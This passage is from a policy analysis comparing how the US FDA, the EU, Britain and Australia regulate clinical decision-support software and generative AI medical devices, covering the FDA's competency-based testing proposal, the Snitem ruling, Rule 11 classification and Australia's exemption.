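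*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the axes with the international standard for device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In those terms, independence matters because nobody has a chance to catch an autonomous device's mistake before it acts. Automation bias also makes people less likely to catch an advisory tool's mistakes, so the difference in risk between autonomous and advisory tools may be smaller than the grid suggests.

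Several of the FDA's refinements address problems specific to conversation. The agency would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the score. It would assess realistic conversations as a whole, because a chat that begins with general facts can end in instructions. It would also count unnecessary alarm as a harm. For example, a chatbot that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would miss no heart attacks among them, but it would also crowd emergency departments with people who had minor problems such as pulled muscles.

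The agency also asks whether patients, and generalists working outside their specialty, are less able to check an output. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA considers this question consistent with the exemption's requirement for independent review. But the two schemes don't match exactly, and the FDA's paper does not change its policy on decision support.

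### Testing a device as if it were a doctor

For ordinary software, reviewers can test a representative sample of inputs and outputs. The FDA doubts that this is practical for a generative device, because the range of possible questions and answers may be too large. Eglovitch (2026) explains in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the agency is considering a "competency-based" approach modelled loosely on medical training. In that training, examiners test a sample of a student's knowledge, and then supervisors watch her work.

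The equivalent of the exam would be a set of standard tests, which the FDA calls benchmarking. They would check ten things, including whether the device recognises emergencies, stays within its intended scope, admits uncertainty and calculates doses correctly. The company would have to test the finished product, not just the foundation model underneath it.

The equivalent of supervised practice would be one or more of five clinical checks. The least demanding is to test the device on past cases. Another is shadow deployment, which means running the device on live cases while hiding its answers from staff. The company could also test the device with actors trained to play patients, ask clinicians to grade its answers, or run a prospective study. The FDA does not expect a prospective study for every device.

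The paper contains 26 questions for the public. Some of the more consequential ones ask:

- whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards;
- whether other AI systems could do some of that monitoring;
- how a device maker should detect and respond to changes that another company makes to the foundation model;
- what would persuade foundation model developers to give the FDA confidential information that device makers could cite;
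- whether systems that plan and carry out several steps by themselves need extra oversight.

The proposed trade between testing and monitoring is the most important. Innolitics, a company that prepares FDA submissions, strongly supports it, arguing that a study before sale tests one version of a model in one group of patients, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. This is true, but monitoring finds those failures through the patients they harm. It also works only if someone notices a bad answer and records it, which is much more likely in a hospital than on a phone at home. Lenz adds that the FDA has offered a similar trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it in practice.

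Lenz also finds that the FDA does not discuss how to specify what a product should do when its outputs vary. A company needs that specification before it can set a pass mark for a test. The same problem arises earlier, in defining the product's intended use.

### The comments

The comment period closed on 19 October. The FDA received more than 500 responses with widely varying advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies were among the respondents.

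The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, supports the two axes as a way to think about risk. But it asks the FDA to decide first whether each function is a device, applying the exclusions in section 520(o), and to place only devices on the grid. It also asks the FDA to clarify that generative AI, a clinical setting, or the presence of safeguards does not by itself determine whether a function is a device. Otherwise, a company that added a clinician's review to an administrative tool might seem to be admitting that the tool was medical.

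The Chamber is right about the order of the steps, because the FDA can't use a discussion of risk to expand the statute's scope. But its request doesn't settle whether any particular chatbot is a device. If companies decide that for themselves, the products whose status is most doubtful may never be assessed on the grid.

The Chamber also warns that sharp boundaries between regions of the grid would encourage companies to design products to fall on one side of a boundary rather than to address risk. The same objection applies to the exemption, because a developer can change a product's status by adding a second option to a list. The Chamber also opposes treating software for patients as riskier in every case, and contrasts a tool that prepares a patient for a future appointment with one that recommends an immediate change of medication. That distinction is sensible for devices, but it isn't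 part of Criterion 3.

Provider groups mainly want the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety and performance of their tools because they believe developers are best equipped to evaluate them, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. The American Hospital Association sent recommendations on the last day, AHA News reported. The American Medical Association (AMA) has separately called for oversight based on risk.

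The providers' argument is hard to reconcile with the exemption. Non-device decision support is exempt from review because a clinician can check it, but clinicians' own representatives say the developer is better placed to do so. Although their comments concern devices and don't formally contradict the exemption, doctors are no better at evaluating a language model when its maker has kept it outside device law.

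Others outside the industry mainly want more monitoring of products after they are sold. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should make sure their products keep working well and that this is "not always happening". She considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous uses of generative AI in health.

Opinion was already divided on whether the FDA needs new tools before the paper appeared. Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* that, after the 2024 advisory meeting, the device lobby AdvaMed argued that the agency's existing powers were sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its pathways.

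### Whether the FDA can judge competence

Some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties and fear confusion among regulators, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. In the United States, the states license doctors and the FDA authorises devices, but an FDA decision to certify a machine as competent to see patients would look much like a medical licence.

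The seriousness of this problem depends on how broad the certificate would be. The FDA has long assessed machines that do part of a professional's job, such as the devices it approved in 1995 to rescreen Pap smears. Finding that a chatbot can safely adjust insulin doses for adults with type 2 diabetes would be the same sort of decision, but finding it competent in primary care would not, because primary care is closer to a job than to an intended use.

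The Chamber objects to the word "competency" for a related reason. It wants evaluation to focus on defined tasks, without implying that software has general, human-like ability. That would also strengthen the FDA's legal position. Lenz suggests that the difference may be smaller than it sounds, since the proposed tests are essentially the verification and validation that device makers already do. She thinks the controls before sale fit existing processes but those after sale may need new authority. The FDA says on its web page that the paper isn't meant to address whether the agency's current powers cover the paper's ideas.

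### What the FDA plans next

On 1 October the FDA published its guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, which runs to the end of September 2027. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that they include draft guidance on generative AI and a final version of the 2025 draft on managing AI-enabled devices throughout their life. The agency took comments on the list until 30 November. According to MedTech Dive, it is also preparing guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but the health department would not say whether the agency is working on a specific policy for generative AI in mental health.

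The FDA can call guidance a priority without setting a deadline for it. Covington notes that the agency published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, the FDA made policy through individual decisions, and it began authorising predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had provided for them.

Some generative products are already reaching patients through an FDA pilot called TEMPO, which exempts participants from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy by phone with an AI voice agent. Other companies avoid device functions. Dexcom, which makes glucose sensors, added generative wellness tips to its over-the-counter products in 2024 and said the feature needed no premarket submission. Suzanne Levy Friedman,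 a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that many companies are keeping to administrative tools and follow-up on established guidelines until the FDA explains what evidence it will require.

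## The same software under European, British and Australian rules

The exemption exists only in US law, so a company that sells its software abroad has to classify it again under each country's rules. For example, a simple program that warns doctors about dangerous drug interactions is usually not a device in the United States, but it is one in the European Union, where its maker will probably need an outside assessment before selling it.

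### The European test

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 defines a device by the purpose its manufacturer intends, much as US law does, but it mentions software explicitly and lists more purposes, including "diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis, treatment or alleviation of disease". The US definition doesn't mention monitoring, prediction or prognosis. In Europe, the maker of a risk score therefore can't avoid the definition by arguing that the software predicts an illness rather than diagnosing it.

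The main guidance comes from the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), in which every member state has a representative. Like the FDA's guidance, it isn't binding. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2019), usually known by its number, MDCG 2019-11, takes a developer through five questions:

1. Is the product software, meaning instructions that process input data and create output data?
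2. Is it an accessory to a device, or does it drive one or influence its use? If so, device law already covers it.
3. Does it do more with data than store, archive, send, losslessly compress or simply search it?
4. Does it do so for the benefit of individual patients?
5. Does it have one of the medical purposes in the definition?

Software that reaches the third question is a device if the answer to each of the last three questions is yes. A system that only stores patients' records fails the third question. A medical atlas or a generic treatment pathway fails the fourth, because neither is directed at a particular patient.

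None of the five questions concerns whether a clinician can check the output, so Europe has no general exemption for advice that a clinician can review. The user doesn't matter either. Software that recommends insulin doses to patients and software that calculates chemotherapy doses for professionals are both devices under the MDCG's guidance. The type of input can determine which of two EU regulations applies, since laboratory diagnostics have their own, but it doesn't take software out of device law. The guidance explicitly excludes risk of harm as a criterion for whether software is a device. Harm matters only later, when the maker works out the product's class.

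These questions would give a different result for the literature tool that answers doctors' questions with citations. Under the 2025 revision of the guidance, a search using natural language processing is not a "simple search" if it contributes to a medical purpose. The company might still argue that a general question, such as how to treat urinary infections in pregnancy, doesn't concern an individual patient. That argument becomes much weaker once the doctor can enter a patient's age, test results and allergies. In the US, the company would instead argue that its citations satisfy Criterion 4, which has no European equivalent.

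### The Snitem case

Europe's leading case on decision support began with a 2014 French decree requiring certification of software that helps doctors prescribe drugs, under rules set by the national health authority. Among other things, the software had to display drug prices and allow doctors to prescribe by generic name.

Snitem, a French trade association for device companies, challenged the decree together with Philips France. EU law bars member states from creating obstacles for a device that carries the CE mark, which shows that the product meets EU requirements. The companies therefore hoped to avoid a requirement in the decree by having the courts find that at least some of their software was a medical device. American software companies have usually argued the opposite, because device status adds requirements in the US.

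France's highest administrative court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which answered in its *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), case C-329/16. The software compared a patient's data with the drugs the doctor was considering to detect contraindications, interactions and excessive doses. The court held that this was a specifically medical purpose, so the software was a medical device for that function, even though it never acted directly in or on the body. Once that function had its CE mark, France could not require further certification for it.

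The court also said that device law does not cover software that only stores and transmits patient data, software that gives the doctor the generic name of a drug, or software that shows the contraindications in the manufacturer's own instructions. If a product combines medical and non-medical modules, only the medical ones need a CE mark, much as US law classifies each function separately.

Suppose a doctor is about to prescribe ibuprofen to a patient who already takes warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding. In Europe, software that finds warfarin in the patient's record and warns her is a medical device, but software that only displays the warnings on the ibuprofen label is not. The FDA's guidance, by contrast, lists drug-interaction alerts among the non-device functions, which makes sense because she can look up the warning on the label in a few seconds.

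But she has no reason to look at the label if the software misses the warfarin, perhaps because another hospital recorded it under a brand name. The European rule fits this kind of error better than the American one does. The American rule gets a simple, useful safety tool to doctors faster, and most interaction checkers apply rules that pharmacists have known for decades.

In a case note, Minssen, Mimler and Mak describe *Snitem* as the court's first decision on whether stand-alone software is a device. Thorogood and colleagues point out that the court relied heavily on what the software did, and much less on advertising or instructions. They expect it to give function more weight in future cases. The EU's definition of intended purpose refers to the maker's own documents and sales material. A careful company can word these to avoid medical claims, but a court that considers function can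 look beyond the wording.

### Rule 11 and the possible harm

Because so much software is a device in Europe, most of the practical argument is about its class. The regulation sets this mainly through Rule 11, which covers software specifically:

- software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa;
- it moves up to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention;
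- it moves up to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration;
- software that monitors physiological processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it monitors vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger;
- all other software is in class I.

These classes don't correspond to the American ones. The maker of class I software generally declares for itself that the product meets the rules. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess devices.

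Read literally, Rule 11 would put a great deal of software in class III. A wrong recommendation about chemotherapy may cause death, and so may a missed drug interaction. The MDCG's guidance avoids this by also considering how much the software contributes to the decision. It uses the risk framework of the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, which the FDA adopted in its 2019 draft and dropped in 2022:

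| Patient's situation | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives clinical management | Software informs clinical management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Class III | Class IIb | Class IIa |
| Serious | Class IIb | Class IIa | Class IIa |
| Non-serious | Class IIa | Class IIa | Class IIa |

In Europe, software that analyses brain images to diagnose an acute stroke and guide treatment is in class III. Software that ranks every available chemotherapy for patients with a BRCA mutation is only in class IIa, because it informs the doctor's decision about a critical disease but doesn't drive it. The FDA draws a similar distinction between a recommendation and a directive, but in the US this can determine whether a product is examined at all, rather than how closely.

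The grid has no cell for class I. The guidance gives only a few examples of class I software, such as an app that helps people conceive by tracking their fertility and one that turns symbols into speech for people who have difficulty talking. In practice, class IIa is the minimum for decision support.

### The 2025 revision

The European Commission's *Update MDCG 2019-11 rev.1* (2025) announced the revised guidance on 17 June 2025. The Estonian medicines agency has issued a translation of the final text, MDCG's *Juhised tarkvara kvalifitseerimiseks ja liigitamiseks* (2025). The revision did not change the basic test. It states that the guidance covers devices containing artificial intelligence, puts more emphasis on a precise intended purpose, and expands the advice on products made of several modules. It also adds examples of software that treats patients and explains how Rule 11 applies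 to software meant to prevent disease.

Several examples are close to the American ones. One program calculates a risk score from breathing rate, heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen level, so that staff can act early and keep patients out of intensive care. The MDCG treats it as a device and does not discuss how often nurses take the readings. A module that raises alarms from the data in an intensive-care record system is also a device, though the record system itself is not. A May 2025 draft of the revision, MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* (2025), also listed as devices an app that tells users their ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and a tool in the health record that recommends treatments and warns of drug interactions.

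The class of machine-learning software also affects how the EU's AI Act treats it. Under the Act, an AI system that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires a third party to assess it (Khan and Saeed, 2026, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). Most machine-learning decision support in class IIa or above will therefore also have to meet the Act's requirements on training data, record-keeping, transparency and human oversight. These requirements have not yet taken effect, and a 2026 amendment allows the Commission to limit some of them where device law already gives equivalent protection.

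Khan and Saeed also describe how a foundation model's legal position depends on its use. Only transparency duties may apply when a hospital uses the model for administration, but it becomes device software when it produces clinical advice about a patient. A company that gives someone else's general model a medical purpose takes on the duties of a high-risk system's provider, even if it can't get the documents it needs from the model's developer.

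### The proposal to amend the regulation

On 16 December 2025, the Commission published a proposal to simplify the device regulation, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023*. The proposal would rewrite Rule 11, among many other changes. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) lists software among the products that would move to a lower risk class, and says the main benefit of moving would be no longer needing a notified body.

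Lawyers disagree about how much software would benefit. Gleiss Lutz, a German firm, reads the new rule as generally placing medical software in class I, which it calls a fundamental change. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* calls the classification changes modest and concludes that almost all device software would stay in class IIa or above.

The two readings may be closer than they look, because a rule can start from class I and then have exceptions broad enough to cover most products. The dispute would then be about the exceptions. COCIR, a European trade association for medical imaging and health software, complains in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software* that the proposed rule's terms "inform", "drive" and "risk of causing" are too open to interpretation. Almost any decision support can be said to inform a doctor, and whether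 it also drives her decision depends on how she uses it. A company that assumed its product would drop to class I could easily be wrong.

The new wording of Rule 11 could move a machine-learning product to class I. If it did, the product would not need third-party assessment as a medical device, and so would also avoid high-risk status under the part of the AI Act that depends on that assessment. The proposal would separately change how the AI Act's list of product laws refers to medical devices.

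The proposal was not yet law in early December 2026. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. Parliament was due to vote in December, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). The Council, which represents the member states' governments, announced its negotiating position on 8 December. The Brussels Times' *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus* (2026) reports that Parliament and the Council can start talks once Parliament has adopted its position, so Rule 11 could still change.

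The Council wants to end routine recertification every five years for most devices. It also supports a tailored exemption for hospitals that make devices for their own use to meet an unmet clinical need. That could help a university hospital that builds its own sepsis alarm, a case the FDA's guidance leaves unclear. TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing organisations, objects in *Medizinprodukte* that the Council's position would create safety gaps by reducing independent checks. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the concern is reasonable for software that changes often.

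### Britain

Great Britain still uses the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which put the older EU directives into British law. The Court of Justice interpreted one of those directives in *Snitem*, so its reasoning fits British law at least as well as it fits the EU's newer regulation. The British definition covers software intended to diagnose, prevent, monitor, treat or alleviate disease, but it doesn't list prediction or prognosis.

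The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, says in its guidance on software and apps that decision support is usually a device if it applies automated reasoning, such as a calculation or an algorithm. Software may fall outside device law if it only provides reference information and the professional relies on their own knowledge. The MHRA also considers whether a professional reviews the raw data behind an interpretation. This factor is the closest British practice comes to Criterion 4, but it appears in guidance and gives developers no statutory right to an exemption.

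Britain differs from the EU mostly in how it classifies devices. It still uses older rules, which have no Rule 11 and put software in class I unless it allows direct diagnosis, monitors vital processes or meets another specific rule. The makers of a treatment-ranking tool can therefore often register it with the MHRA and declare its compliance themselves, whereas in the EU a notified body must assess it.

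In 2022, after a public consultation, the government announced that it would change this by aligning its classes for software with the international forum's framework, which would move many products into higher classes. It also planned to define software in law. The MHRA's wider reforms for software and AI include the AI Airlock, in which companies and the regulator test difficult products together. Stricter rules on how devices are monitored after sale took effect in June 2025, and in September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to advise on rules for AI in health care. The new classes for software do not appear to have become law yet.

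If both plans went ahead, Britain could end up with stricter rules for software than the EU. Britain would replace its current system with a stricter one, modelled on the same framework as Rule 11, while the EU would relax its own. Companies may not notice much difference at first, because Britain still accepts many devices that carry the European CE mark.

### Australia's exemption

Australia is the only one of the three with an exemption that resembles the American one. Since 25 February 2021, its device regulations have exempted decision support software that meets three conditions:

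- its sole purpose is to provide or support a recommendation to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing, curing or alleviating a disease or injury;
- its maker does not intend it to directly process or analyse a medical image or a signal from another medical device;
- its maker does not intend it to replace the professional's clinical judgement about diagnosis or treatment.

The first two conditions are close to Criteria 3 and 1, but the Australian text doesn't mention patterns, and the word "directly" leaves developers some room for interpretation. Evans reads the US clause on signals narrowly, which would let software use heartbeat intervals already stored in a patient's record. That reading fits the Australian wording fairly well.

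The third condition is weaker than Criterion 4 because, as worded, it doesn't require the software to show the basis for its recommendation. A large neural network that ranked treatments without an explanation could arguably qualify, provided its maker left the decision to the doctor. This matters because almost every maker of decision support says that the doctor makes the final decision. The conditions also don't mention urgency.

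Australia partly makes up for this by still regulating exempt products as medical devices. The supplier doesn't have to enter an exempt product in the national register of therapeutic goods, which would normally require evidence that the product meets the rules. But the supplier must tell the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), the national regulator, that it is selling the product. The product must still meet the basic principles of safety and performance, and the rules on advertising and reporting adverse events still apply.

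### Four tools in four systems

Suppose a company sells four tools to hospitals. The first checks new prescriptions against the patient's record for drug interactions. The second ranks chemotherapy drugs and shows the studies behind the ranking. The third uses hourly vital signs to warn nurses of sepsis. The fourth uses age, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol to estimate a patient's risk of a heart attack in the next year. The company explains each tool as well as it can.

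| Tool | United States | European Union | Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-interaction checker | Not a device | Device, probably class IIa | Device, probably class I | Device, probably exempt |
| Ranked list of treatments | Not a device | Device, class IIa | Device, probably class I | Device, probably exempt |
| Sepsis alarm | Device, class II | Device, probably class IIb | Device, probably class IIa or IIb | Device, and not exempt if it analyses a monitor's signals |
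| One-year risk score | Device, but probably under enforcement discretion | Device, probably class IIa | Device, probably class I | Device, probably exempt |

Some of these entries are judgements. The sepsis alarm would be in class III in Europe if the company claimed that the alarm diagnosed sepsis, because sepsis is a critical condition. In Australia, an alarm that used only readings typed in by nurses might not be excluded by the condition on signals, but the company would then have to show that the alarm left clinical judgement to staff. The risk score could lose its enforcement discretion in the US if the FDA decided that a single score was not clinically appropriate.

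The legal labels differ more than the practical results. In the US, Britain and probably Australia, the sepsis alarm is the only one of the four products that someone outside the company has to examine before sale. For the other three, the US relies on its exemption and enforcement discretion, Britain puts them in a class in which makers assess their own products, and Australia probably exempts them from registration. Only the EU requires an outside assessment of all four. If the EU's proposal does put most software in class I, its rules will move much closer to the others.

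The bigger difference is in reporting after sale. All four tools are devices in the EU, Britain and Australia, so their makers must report serious incidents. In the US, only the sepsis alarm's maker has to do so in practice. The interaction checker and the ranked list aren't devices under US law, and the FDA probably wouldn't enforce its requirements for the risk score.

### Sorting by input, by checkability and by harm

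The European system shows that a regulator can manage without a test based on input. In Europe, software that finds an irregular rhythm in five heartbeat intervals and software that ranks treatments from a cardiologist's written diagnosis are both devices. Rule 11 classifies them by the decisions they influence, and may put them in the same class. No one has to decide whether readings taken every four hours are a pattern, but companies lose the early certainty that a test based on input can offer.

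Rule 11 classifies software by the harm it could lead to, which matters most to patients but is difficult to judge in advance. Almost any medical error may cause death in the wrong circumstances, so the MDCG needed a second factor, the software's influence on the decision. That factor is about as vague as the FDA's distinction between recommending and directing. It also hasn't exempted simple software from outside review. Even an interaction checker that applies published rules probably has to go to a notified body, which a small developer may not be able to afford.

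Only the US gives developers a strong legal reason to make their software checkable, because doing so can keep it from being regulated as a device. In Europe, a chemotherapy tool that displays every study it relies on is in the same class as one that displays none. However, the AI Act will require transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems, so much of the machine-learning software that counts as a device in Europe will have to be checkable anyway. The European approach seems to fit the experiments on automation bias better, because a doctor who can review the software's reasoning may still accept a wrong answer, and an outside assessor has at least looked at how often the software gives one.

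For a low-risk tool such as the interaction checker, Australia's arrangement is probably the best of the four. The supplier avoids the cost of registration, while the regulator knows the product exists and hears about serious harm. The FDA couldn't copy this arrangement on its own, because its reporting rules apply only to devices. It could come close for software under enforcement discretion by enforcing the reporting rules and waiving the rest.
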